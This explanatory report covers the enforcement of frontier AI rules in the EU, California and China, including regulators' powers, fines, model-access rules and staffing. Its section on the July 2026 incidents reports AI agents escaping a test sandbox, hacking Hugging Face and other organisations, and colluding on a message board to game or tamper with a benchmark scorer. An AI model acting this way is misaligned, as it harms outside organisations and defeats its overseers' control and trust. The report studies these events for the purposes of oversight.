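# Enforcing frontier AI rules in the EU, California and China: penalties, staff and technical expertise

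## The agencies, their sanctions and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The European Union, California and China all have rules that apply to companies that train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's rules are in its AI Act, California's in a 2025 statute called SB 53, and China's in a set of measures on internet services and generative AI. How firmly any of them binds a developer depends partly on what a regulator can do after a breach, and just as much on whether the regulator has the staff, access and testing skill to detect one.

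### Which developers the rules cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to measure, so the EU and California count the arithmetic operations used in training instead. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, presumes that a model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also decide to put a model in that category. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations including fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Some of SB 53's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU category does not depend on revenue. China's 2023 measures on generative AI use neither training compute nor revenue as a test and apply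 to services that companies offer to the public.

### The agencies

In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. Its tasks include developing ways to evaluate models and investigating possible infringements, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. The Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had appointed 60 independent experts for two-year terms to a scientific panel that advises the office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model that can trigger an evaluation.

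In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally handles emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. If a developer breaks the law, the state attorney general is responsible for suing the developer.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's lead regulator for internet services and generative AI, but other bodies do much of the technical work. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the security standards for generative AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests models. The newest body is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes.

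| Body | Role | Power to punish a developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, European Commission | Supervises and evaluates general-purpose AI models | The Commission imposes fines and can call for changes to a model or its withdrawal |
| Scientific panel, EU | Advises the AI Office and sends it alerts | None |
| Attorney general, California | Investigates and sues | Only through a court |
| Cal OES, California | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | None |
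| CAC, China | Regulates internet services and generative AI | Imposes administrative penalties itself |
| TC260, China | Writes security standards | None |
| CAICT, China | Tests models | None |
| CnAISDA, China | Links Chinese AI safety institutions with each other and with foreign ones | None |

On paper, only the EU lets the same institution test models and punish developers. In California and China, officials who want to act on technical evidence have to get it from outside their own agency.

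### Fines, penalties and orders

*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission decides the fine, but must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can afterwards cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

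In California, by contrast, a company pays no civil penalty until the attorney general has sued and won or the company has settled. A civil penalty is money that a court orders a company to pay to the state without a criminal conviction. SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation, whatever the company's size. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The total depends on how many violations the court counts. The attorney general can also use the Unfair Competition Law, an older and much broader statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and underlies the suit California brought against OpenAI in November 2026.

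Chinese agencies mostly use administrative penalties. The agency finds the breach, chooses the sanction and imposes it without first going to court. Penalties range from a warning or a fine to suspension of a service and loss of a licence. A company can contest the decision only after the agency has made it. In this one respect, the EU's fines are closer to China's penalties than to California's, because the regulator imposes them before any court review.

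For a rich developer, an order to change a model or take it off the market may hurt more than any of these payments. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. California would need a court injunction. In China, suspending a service has much the same effect as withdrawing the model.

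### Why a regulator needs technical capacity

The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. If nobody can carry out the evaluation, the Commission cannot use this power.

Model evaluation means structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, including tests for dangerous capabilities. *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission edition) allows the AI Office to run such tests, request access to the model and its source code, and bring in independent experts. To use these powers, the AI Office needs people who can design the tests and interpret the results, and it needs developers to give it access to their models. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled in the months before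 August 2026 to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

A regulator that cannot test a model has to rely mainly on the developer's own account of it, given in published safety frameworks, incident reports and answers to questions. Other sources include whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects, and victims who complain. Even an honest developer's account can be wrong, because the developer may not know what its own models have been doing, as was the case with OpenAI in July 2026.

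### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion into part of its production systems. It said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. An agent here is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself over many steps. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had reported the matter to law enforcement and did not know which model had powered the attacker.

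Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI ran them with reduced refusals and without the filters it uses on its public products. The agents left the closed test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

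One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release and has since deactivated. The prototype was never on the market, so no regulator could have ordered OpenAI to withdraw it.

The outside investigators METR and Redwood Research later read about 1,300 agent transcripts from the days around the attack. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents most often wrote in their reasoning that they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to get the solutions. They wanted to trick the scorer or tamper with it.

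Published accounts differ on how long the attack lasted, mostly because they measure different periods. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, or about four and a half days. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the agents spent the first part of that period on other parties' systems and entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July. They were therefore inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives the shorter figure as the length of the whole attack.

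The number of agents is less certain. Hugging Face's reconstruction mostly refers to "the agent", but a coordinated intrusion might well look like the work of a single agent to the company under attack. The attorney general alleges "hundreds" of agents. Greenblatt counts about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat between 7 and 13 July, and says about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. His count is the best available because it rests on records from inside OpenAI, and it is consistent with the attorney general's "hundreds".

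Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 separate actions. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed. The successful ones took the agents deep into the company's internal network and gave them several of its credentials. The loss to customers was small by comparison. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, and read some operational records about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI also found that its agents had got into four accounts on four other online services.

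Accounts differ on who detected the attack. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security signals, flagged the intrusion while it was happening. OpenAI said in its first statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally." The attorney general says OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

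The chronology in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is partly consistent with both. On 16 July, after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July it identified an intrusion in its own systems and began to investigate. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation, learned that they had already been revoked, and realised that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI therefore did detect the intrusion in its own network, ten days after the attack's first recorded action, but it learned of its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face by talking to Hugging Face. There had been earlier signs of trouble. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own later account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

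This complicates the case for testing. A regulator with access to GPT-5.6 Sol could have established that the model was good at hacking, which OpenAI was measuring at the time. But to see the 700 agents at work, it would have needed the logs of OpenAI's internal runs and people able to read them quickly. Even METR and Redwood Research worked under limits agreed with OpenAI, and did not assess the effectiveness of its safeguards or the full extent of the security breach.

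### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July, went through 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by the following day. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems during a hacking exercise, the earliest in April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

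Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that hosted the tests, so they could reach real systems without breaking out of anything. The models responded differently to evidence that they were not in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that one target was a real company but carried on, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

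Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which also covered a fourth case, the company judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, again after a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, in a test that Irregular ran. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

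Anthropic's cases are in one way more troubling for a regulator than the attack on Hugging Face, whose security team noticed it. Claude models entered three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had detected anything. If Anthropic had not gone looking, no agency would have had a complaint to follow up.

European officials heard about the incidents from the developers. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, said of the OpenAI case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reports. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them privately before going public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both statements can be true, since a briefing to the Commission need not reach members of Parliament. The Commission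 could do little to demand more at that point. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied to developers since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, twenty days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

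## Fines and orders under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order developers to change or withdraw them, and impose fines. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, but Article 88 makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the rules on these models, according to recital 31 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

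The duties that the Commission enforces are in Articles 53 to 55. Under Article 53, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk. Their developers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini summarises the rules. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out ways to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

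The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission therefore probably could not have tested the unreleased prototype behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. It could still ask OpenAI about such a prototype if it needed the answer to judge whether OpenAI was meeting its duties for released models.

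### Documents and information

The Commission can request information from a developer without suspecting a breach. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, it can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It can also request information on behalf of the scientific panel, if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn the developer of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

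A developer has to answer a request under Article 91, which has no exception for trade secrets. Its lawyers can reply for it, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or wrong. The developer can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline expires. Before sending a request, the AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which gives the developer a chance to narrow the request or make it unnecessary.

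### Model evaluation and access

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is meeting its duties, but only if the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives.

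The technology industry association CCIA Europe argued in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (April 2026) that access to models should be a last resort. The Act comes close to that position for compliance checks, where the AI Office can evaluate a model only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. That condition does not apply to systemic risk, so the AI Office can go straight to an evaluation if it is worried about what a model can do.

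Article 92 permits access through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model, or through other technical means, including source code. The Commission spelled out those means in its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They include:

- the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves
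- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while evaluators interact with it
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The Commission can also require the developer to disable any logging of the evaluators' activity. This prevents the developer from learning which tests the AI Office runs and preparing the model for them.

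CCIA Europe objected to the breadth of the access and to the Commission's power to have logging disabled. It argued that disabling logs conflicts with the developer's duty under Article 55 to keep the model secure. This objection has some merit, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and without logs the developer could not tell whether someone was misusing an evaluator's account. According to PPC Land (2026), the March 2026 draft of the rules already limited the power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission kept both the power and the limit in the final rules, and dropped only the wording that would have also let it have logging measures removed.

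The Commission added a sentence on proportionality to the final rules. The draft had listed the forms of access without tying them to the purpose of the evaluation. The Dutch business association AI & Partners asked the Commission to limit access to what was "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", PPC Land reported. The final rules say access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", a somewhat looser limit than the association requested.

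A developer has few ways to resist. It must provide the access by the deadline, without technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. If the Commission appoints outside experts, the developer can send reasoned comments on their independence or expertise, and the Commission must itself look at any contracts between the experts and AI developers in the previous 12 months. AI & Partners complained that a developer could not contest the terms of access before complying, and the final rules did not add a procedure for that.

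### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" measures, but the threat of a fine makes these requests orders in practice. Each request must be "necessary and appropriate", and the other conditions depend on the measure.

The Act's clause on compliance orders covers only Articles 53 and 54, according to the European Commission's text. It omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If the developer of a frontier model failed to report serious incidents, the Commission could not use this clause to order it to start reporting them. It could fine the developer, or evaluate the model and then order the developer to reduce the risk.

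Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model without evaluating it first, although the Commission must do an evaluation before the much less drastic step of ordering the developer to reduce a risk. In court, the developer would presumably argue that withdrawal was not "necessary and appropriate" if a smaller change would have been enough.

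Before the Commission issues an order, the AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by offering remedies, without a finding that they broke the law. Making such an offer is probably the developer's best way out of a dispute, but the Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments.

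In urgent cases, the procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it has made a preliminary finding that the developer has infringed the Act.

CCIA Europe argued that this power is unlawful because the AI Act provides for interim measures against AI systems but not against models, and the Commission cannot use implementing rules to give itself powers that the Act does not contain. The Commission kept the power, citing Articles 92(6) and 101(6) as its legal basis. Those articles authorise rules on evaluations and on proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither mentions interim measures, so a developer that received such an order would have a serious argument against it.

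CCIA Europe also complained that the developer would have no right to be heard first. Article 94 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*) gives model developers the general procedural rights in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation. Those include a hearing, though the Commission is least likely to hold one beforehand when an order is urgent.

### How the Commission sets a fine

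The maximum fine under Article 101 depends on *T*, the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 0.03 × *T*

Three percent of annual turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million. Below that turnover, the maximum fine stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of a smaller company's turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15%. For breaches of the rules on AI systems, the Act limits smaller companies' fines to the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, but Article 101 makes no such exception.

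The European Commission's text of Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine:

- The developer infringed a relevant provision of the Act.
- It failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
- It failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93.
- It failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

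Whatever the ground for a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so harmful behaviour by a model is not enough on its own. To show intent or negligence, the Commission will often need to know what the developer's staff knew about the model and when.

A developer that withholds documents or blocks an evaluation can be fined for that alone, even if its model is harmless and it has met every other duty. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, explained in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can be fined for "refusing an information request, giving misleading answers, or blocking a model evaluation". Without this rule, a developer with something to hide could protect itself by refusing to cooperate.

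Article 101 sets a single maximum fine for all four grounds, including refusing information or access. Christoph instead gives a lower maximum for such refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match the ones in Article 99 for misleading information about AI systems.

When setting a fine up to the maximum, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also consider any binding commitments and any commitments made under a code of practice. Signing the code can therefore help a developer when the Commission sets the fine, although it gives no immunity. The Act has no scale or starting amount for fines, so developers cannot calculate a likely fine in advance.

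### From preliminary findings to the Court of Justice

The Commission can gather information, test a model and order measures before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. Once it has opened proceedings and reached preliminary findings, it must send the findings to the developer and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft had allowed 14 days. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

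The reply can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes of evidence. The rules do not provide for an oral hearing. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late, but it can extend the deadline if the developer asks in time and gives good reasons.

The developer can see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. The company itself gets the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, apart from the authorities' internal papers, but they may not share the contents with the company. This protects competitors and whistleblowers, but it also prevents the developer's own engineers, who may understand the model best, from checking some of the technical evidence against the company.

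If the Commission then imposes a fine, the developer can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, so it can change the amount as well as rule on whether the Commission acted lawfully. An appeal carries some risk for the developer because the Court can increase the fine.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It greatly strengthened the AI Office's powers over AI systems, which are products or services that run on a model, but did not change Articles 91 to 93 and 101, which cover models. For example, ChatGPT is a system and GPT-5.6 Sol is a model.

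The AI Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It is also responsible for AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including systems that banks and law enforcement agencies provide. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, the new powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

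| Power | Over general-purpose models | Over AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Demand access for testing | Yes | Yes |
| Enter a company's premises in the EU | No | Yes |
| Question staff | No express power | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order a company to preserve data and documents | No express power | Yes |
| Impose fines | Yes | Yes |
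| Impose daily penalties | No clear power | Yes |

The table helps explain some confusing press reports about staff interviews. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission "reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations", and JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* also describes officials questioning staff. Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the procedural rules let officials question employees about a model. Under Article 91, the company answers through its authorised representatives. The reports may refer to the omnibus, which allows officials inspecting a company's premises to ask staff for oral or written explanations.

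Officials investigating a model can still invite employees to talk voluntarily, and employees can approach the AI Office themselves. The Commission has opened a whistleblower channel for people who work with developers, and another channel for companies that build on a model and want to report its developer (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

An inspection concerning ChatGPT might also produce evidence about the model behind it. The omnibus restricts the use of inspection material to the purposes of the AI Act, which seems to permit its use in a case about a model. But the AI Office would first need a proper reason to inspect the system, such as a suspected breach of the rules on transparency or prohibited practices. The main rules on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Officials can enter premises only in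 the EU, which limits what they can learn about a developer that does most of its research in California or China.

The difference between models and systems also matters for daily penalties, which accumulate until a company complies. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows the Commission to impose them. Under the omnibus, the AI Office can also impose them on companies responsible for AI systems, at up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. At the maximum rate, the penalties reach 3% of annual turnover after 219 days (0.03 ÷ 0.05 × 365).

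The rules are inconsistent on daily penalties for model developers. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its list of factors for setting the amount, and the procedural rules mention such payments in their time limits. But the sentence in Article 101 that gives the Commission its power covers only fines, and the Act sets no rate or conditions for daily penalties on model developers. The omnibus sets both for AI systems. The better reading is that the Commission cannot impose daily penalties over a model. It can consider how long an infringement lasted when setting a fine, and it could presumably send a new request and fine a second refusal. That would be much slower, since each fine needs its own preliminary findings and time for a reply.

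### Conduct before August 2026 and older models

The Commission got its enforcement powers a year after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. During that year, the Commission says in its question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office received information from developers, held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about their handling of systemic risk, and built up the structures and skills it would need for enforcement. The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

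Neither the Act nor the procedural rules settle whether the Commission can fine a developer for a breach that began and ended in the year before August 2026. The duties were already binding then, and the rules let the Commission impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, with no exception for that year. But Article 101 did not yet apply to model developers, and EU law restricts retroactive penalties. A developer would almost certainly rely on that restriction in court.

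The Commission has a stronger case if a breach continued after 2 August, as inadequate documentation or a failure to report a serious incident might. For a continuing breach, the five-year limitation period starts only when the breach ends. It restarts each time the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission can also ask about earlier events if the answers are relevant to whether the developer complies with the Act. The attack on Hugging Face took place before the Commission's powers began, but a misleading answer about it in September 2026 would have been a new ground for a fine.

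Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini. OpenAI gets no such delay for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026. The AI Office may therefore be able to enforce the duties for a company's newest model before it can do so for an older one that many customers still use.

### Whether the Commission must go step by step

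Christoph describes the powers as "designed to escalate in sequence", from information requests to evaluations and then to orders. The main objection to this design is that it is slow. Each step needs its own request and deadline, and evaluating a frontier model takes time even when the developer cooperates. OpenAI's agents carried out their attack in July in about four and a half days. A regulator that had to complete every step before acting could not stop a similar attack.

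The Act requires some steps to be taken in order. The AI Office must find the available information insufficient before it tests a model for compliance, and it must evaluate the model before it orders the developer to reduce a risk. But it can investigate a systemic risk without first requesting information, and structured dialogues are always optional. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act without having ordered it to comply, and Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a model is withdrawn. If interim measures survive a legal challenge, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.

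Much of the caution therefore comes from the Commission's own policy. It calls compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers where dialogues are not enough. This is reasonable because developers know far more about their models than the AI Office does, and a conversation can clear up a misunderstanding faster than a formal request. Access to weights and source code creates security risks, so it makes sense to try less intrusive methods first. Courts are also more likely to uphold a fine or an order if the Commission has gathered solid evidence and given the developer a chance to fix the problem.

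These reasons are strongest for documentation and other slow-moving problems, and weakest when a model is already causing harm. The Commission could keep dialogues as its normal method and still go directly to an evaluation or an order in an emergency. Its record under the Digital Services Act suggests that it can open cases quickly but takes longer to impose penalties. The law's main duties took effect for large platforms in August 2023. The Commission started proceedings against X within months, and against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta later, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph.

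## Staff, scientific panel and outside evaluators of the EU AI Office

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, "including over 40 in its AI safety unit", which evaluates frontier models. She added that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

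The European Commission says the office has six units, but only the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit are mainly concerned with enforcing the AI Act. The others promote research, innovation and the use of AI in fields such as robotics and health. The two enforcement units had 71 staff at the end of July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That is about half the office's staff. The compliance unit also deals with the Act's rules on AI systems, so the number working mainly on frontier models is probably closer to 40 than to 71.

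### The reports of 36 and 38 staff

Just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August, The Next Web reported that the unit evaluating cutting-edge models employed 36 people. This must be the AI Safety unit, although the number is slightly lower than Virkkunen's, perhaps because of vacancies or temporary staff. Virkkunen's figure is better because she gave it in a formal reply to Parliament and the New York Times also counted about 40 people in September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

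The number 38 comes from an Associated Press story of 31 July. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies", but does not say which unit they would join. They can hardly all have been new to the two enforcement units, which had 71 people in total. That would have left only 33 people there before the expansion, fewer than the safety unit alone had in June.

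The figure more likely refers to jobs that the Commission was advertising at the time. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027, mainly in the two enforcement units. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, so nobody hired through this call could have been monitoring AI companies in August. The jobs also depended on budgets that the EU had not yet agreed.

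Some of the 40 will be lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The technology specialists will build and run model evaluations and investigate suspected breaches. The Commission is looking for skills including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights, and interpretability (studying how models work internally). If it fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027.

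### Budget, pay and recruitment

When the Commission was planning the AI Office in early 2024, it expected to need about 100 staff, including 20 transferred from elsewhere in the Commission. It did not plan on any additional money from the EU's 2021–2027 budget, Euronews (2024) reported. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) cites figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, that put the office's budget at €46.5 million.

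The office had more than 125 staff by then and planned to hire another 35 by the end of 2025, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" in June 2026 suggests that it fell short. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission also planned to add 53 staff. They would handle the centralised enforcement that the Digital Omnibus later introduced and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. Growth in total staff may therefore add little to the office's capacity to test frontier models.

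Pay is one obstacle to recruitment. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with little tax to pay, according to Transformer. These are good salaries in most of Europe, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer more.

Hiring also takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The 2027 jobs require candidates to know a second EU language, pass a selection test and work in Brussels. The first contract lasts one year, although the Commission can extend it to a total of six. An engineer with a secure job at an AI company might hesitate to leave it on those terms.

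The office has nevertheless recruited some people with relevant experience. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. At least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025.

Two senior posts, head of AI safety and lead scientific adviser, took especially long to fill. Both were vacant when the office started work in June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). The Commission filled the safety post 18 months later with Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). The office therefore oversaw the drafting of the Code of Practice with both posts vacant.

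The lead scientific adviser, whose job includes evaluating general-purpose models, works outside the six units. Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty a year later. Politis reported that the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, by the end of July 2026. Abate had at most a few months in the post before the office could start compelling developers to cooperate.

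### The scientific panel

The scientific panel gives the office access to experts who would not take a full-time job in Brussels. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 and can renew their terms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel must include at least one expert from every EU member state and each participating neighbouring country, and no more than three from any country. At least 80% of members must come from these countries, which leaves up to 12 places for people from elsewhere. The rules make the panel broadly representative, but they reserve nearly half of its places for one expert from each member state, regardless of where the best evaluators are.

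Under Article 68 of the AI Act, members of the scientific panel must be independent of all AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone in their panel work. Each must publish a declaration of interests. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Ó hÉigeartaigh and two other members work at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge. Members with university jobs can advise the office, but they have limited time for a long investigation.

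The panel held its first regular meeting shortly before August and a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. It then helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Almost six months after the panel was appointed, members were still discussing what their initial work should cover in several areas, including model evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

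### How a qualified alert works

Article 90 of the Act sets out how the panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert and what happens next:

1. The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category.
2. The panel sends the AI Office an alert that gives the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It can include information that it gathered on its own initiative.
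3. The Commission informs the AI Board and can then use its powers to investigate.
4. The AI Office tells the Board about any measures it takes.

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it does not have to evaluate the model or take any other action against the developer. It can also investigate a systemic risk without an alert. Alerts are probably useful mainly because they put a reasoned warning from independent scientists on record. If the Commission did nothing and the model later caused serious harm, the Commission would have to explain why it had not acted.

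The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by early December 2026 and did not mention one in its account of the November meeting. Article 90 does not require the Commission to publish alerts, so the panel may have sent one privately. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were obvious candidates for an alert, but the Commission was already asking both companies about them, so an alert would have added little.

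### Contractors and scientists from other EU bodies

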